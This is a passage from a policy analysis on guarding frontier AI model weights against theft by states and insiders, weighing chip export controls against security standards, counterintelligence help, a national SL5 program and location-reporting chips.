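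Chinese theft of American technology did not begin with the chip controls. Linwei Ding started copying Google's documents around May 2022, about five months before BIS imposed them. In testimony to a US commission on China in April, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of several ways China acquires American technology, along with buying compiled data and intercepting data in transit. Lifting the controls would remove one motive for theft but leave others, such as saving money and learning what American models can do. It would also give a thief more chips to run a stolen model on.

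### How a short open-weight gap makes theft less valuable

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with an index that combines benchmark results. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed-weight model to score at least that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. By December the leading closed-weight model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

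Other measures give a similar or somewhat longer gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cited an estimate of four months by the research group Epoch AI. In July, the British government estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking.

A thief's advantage lasts only until an equally good model is free to download. If the open-weight gap stays constant, the head start in months is:

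head start = open-weight gap + time between the theft and the model's release

The last term is negative if the thief finishes copying after the release. The table shows the result for today's three-month gap and for a nine-month gap.

| When the thief finishes copying the weights | Head start with a three-month gap | Head start with a nine-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 6 months | 12 months |
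| On the day of release | 3 months | 9 months |
| Six weeks after release | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Six months after release | None | 3 months |

With a gap of only three months between the thief's models and the leading ones, even modest delays make theft much less useful. The AI Diffusion Rule's six-month test for outgoing data would have made stealing a newly released model pointless as a way to catch up, if the limit held and the thief needed the complete weights. A thief may still want a particular model for other reasons, such as finding flaws in a system its rivals use.

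The gap measured from public releases understates what a thief could gain from an unreleased model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the government should help protect these models in particular. Unreleased models are mostly kept at the developers' own facilities, so export rules for data centers that serve customers abroad would not protect them.

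The gap also depends on chip policy. Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day each day since. If each new Kimi model started about two months behind and nobody else published a better one, the gap just before the next release would be about eight months on a six-month schedule and 14 months on a yearly one.

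Other developers also publish models, so the actual change would probably be smaller. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under the new restrictions. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, so for now it would limit the gap to about six months even if Chinese developers stopped publishing.

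If chip restrictions slow Chinese developers, closed-weight American models stay ahead for longer and become more valuable to steal. A government that tightens the restrictions therefore has more reason to improve security as well. Officials have seldom acknowledged this link between the denial argument and the custody argument. CNAS (2025) recommended both better chip controls for adversaries and higher security requirements for AI developers and data centers.

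### What else could protect weights?

The table compares four other measures. The costs are rough, and no government has tried any of them in full.

| Measure | What it would stop | Cost | What it requires | Does it need chip restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding security standards for American developers | Most theft by criminals and employees, at home and abroad | At SL3, at least 5% of a large developer's staff | A law and qualified inspectors | No, and it could replace them for protecting American models |
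| Government counterintelligence help | Some recruitment of employees and some state hacking | No public estimate | Intelligence staff, security clearances and companies' cooperation | No |
| A national program to reach SL5 | Most top-priority state operations against models in special facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Years of work on hardware, software and buildings | No |
| Chips that report their location | Some smuggling, but no copying of weights | Probably small for each chip, but unproven | New chip features, and inspectors to follow up | Yes |

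#### Binding standards for developers

Although Congress can't order a company in Abu Dhabi to screen its technicians, it can bar American developers from storing model weights at sites that don't screen theirs. Under such a law, a developer could keep the weights of its most capable models only at sites that met a fixed standard, whether in the United States or abroad. A foreign operator that wanted the developer's business would have to accept the standard in its contract.

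A duty to secure valuable weights would protect American models more precisely than a chip license. It would apply to every site that held such weights, including those in Texas, Warsaw and Kuala Lumpur, where an American company now needs no export license for its chips. It would not affect a data center used only to recommend videos. The duty would continue after the chips arrived, and it would apply even if the data center used Chinese chips.

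The law would not cover models made by foreign developers. American inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter a site, and no contract could stop the host government from seizing the servers. The law would also need to define clearly which models it covered and exempt those no better than models anyone can download for free.

The largest developers could afford to meet SL3. At $500,000 a person, the 200-person security team in the earlier example would cost $100 million a year, not counting equipment or slower research. Requiring SL3 of all developers would also remove the disadvantage that careful companies now have against careless ones. But SL3 is not meant to stop capable states, and developers couldn't comply with a law requiring SL5 today because it would take equipment that doesn't exist.

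The Trump administration could add security requirements to its existing informal licensing system for models without waiting for Congress. Conner reports that it is unclear who has access to the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If foreign operators don't have access, they can't prepare for its requirements.

#### Counterintelligence help

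Companies can watch their own networks, but they can't read a foreign intelligence agency's messages or know which of their engineers it is trying to recruit. On November 30, 2026, Feldman and colleagues gave the president eight proposals for securing AI companies.

IFP says such help could involve intelligence agencies collecting information about plans to steal, change or sabotage AI systems and reporting it to developers, both regularly and in emergencies. The agencies would also speed up security clearances so that key employees could read this information. Employees would have a clear way to report threats and suspicious approaches. A few people who could undermine a model's security by themselves might need special protection.

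IFP also wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems in exercises every three months. They would use software flaws the maker doesn't know about, break into buildings, trick employees, and start some attacks with a real employee's password. Developers would have to fix the serious problems quickly. These exercises could be a much better test than a paper audit of whether a site can withstand an attack by a state.

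Earlier attention from counterintelligence might have helped in the Ding case, since Ding was seeking investors for a Chinese company while he still worked at Google. It might also have helped in the case of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Grunewald reports that the US government suspects a former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy.

This kind of help doesn't depend on chip restrictions and could start without new hardware. It works best in the United States, where American agencies can question people and get warrants. But closer screening of employees for foreign influence could fall heavily on engineers born in China, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

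#### A national program to reach SL5

IFP proposes a national program in which the White House would coordinate several departments and intelligence agencies for two or three years. As part of this, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs automatically and to prove mathematically that important code does what it should. IFP says a leading developer may have billions of lines of code, too many to check by hand.

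The government has not always shared its technology for making equipment tamper-resistant, and IFP also wants it to license some of this to industry. BIS would map the supply chain for AI hardware and software, including shipping routes, to find where someone could alter a part. The government might also keep a reserve of critical components, as it does with oil.

If the full-scale facilities cost $50 billion, that would equal about 7% of the roughly $670 billion that America's largest technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026. The country would then have a few places to train and use its most dangerous models with a reasonable chance of keeping out a top-priority state operation. No chip restriction offers that, because refusing chips to other countries does not make American facilities more secure.

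The program would not protect an ordinary AI service in Abu Dhabi, because SL5 as now drafted requires isolation from the internet. But some of the technology, such as tamper-resistant hardware, could later protect models that serve customers abroad. BIS could then require it as a condition of a chip license, or Congress could require developers to use it.

#### Chips that report their location

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from trusted servers nearby and signing each answer with a secret key. BIS suggested this ping-time method to national operators in the AI Diffusion Rule. Knowing that a chip is within 500 kilometers of a server is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from mainland China, but not enough to tell Hanoi from it, because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border.

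A smuggler can unplug a chip or block its signals, so the most useful warning may be that chips have stopped responding. If 2,000 chips registered in Malaysia stopped responding, BIS would know which building to inspect, and it might find out within days instead of from trade statistics a year later. This could make a large difference because BIS has about a dozen officers abroad. Some chips would stop responding for harmless reasons, such as a power cut or a repair, so someone would still have to visit.

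Location reports would not show that someone had copied weights, or that a customer in Beijing was renting chips that stay in Malaysia. But location reports and confidential computing both use a secret key in the chip and a way to check its signatures, so money spent on making these hard to forge could help protect weights too.

This is the only one of the four measures that has no purpose without chip restrictions. BIS needs to know that a chip has moved to China only because the owner needed permission to send it there.
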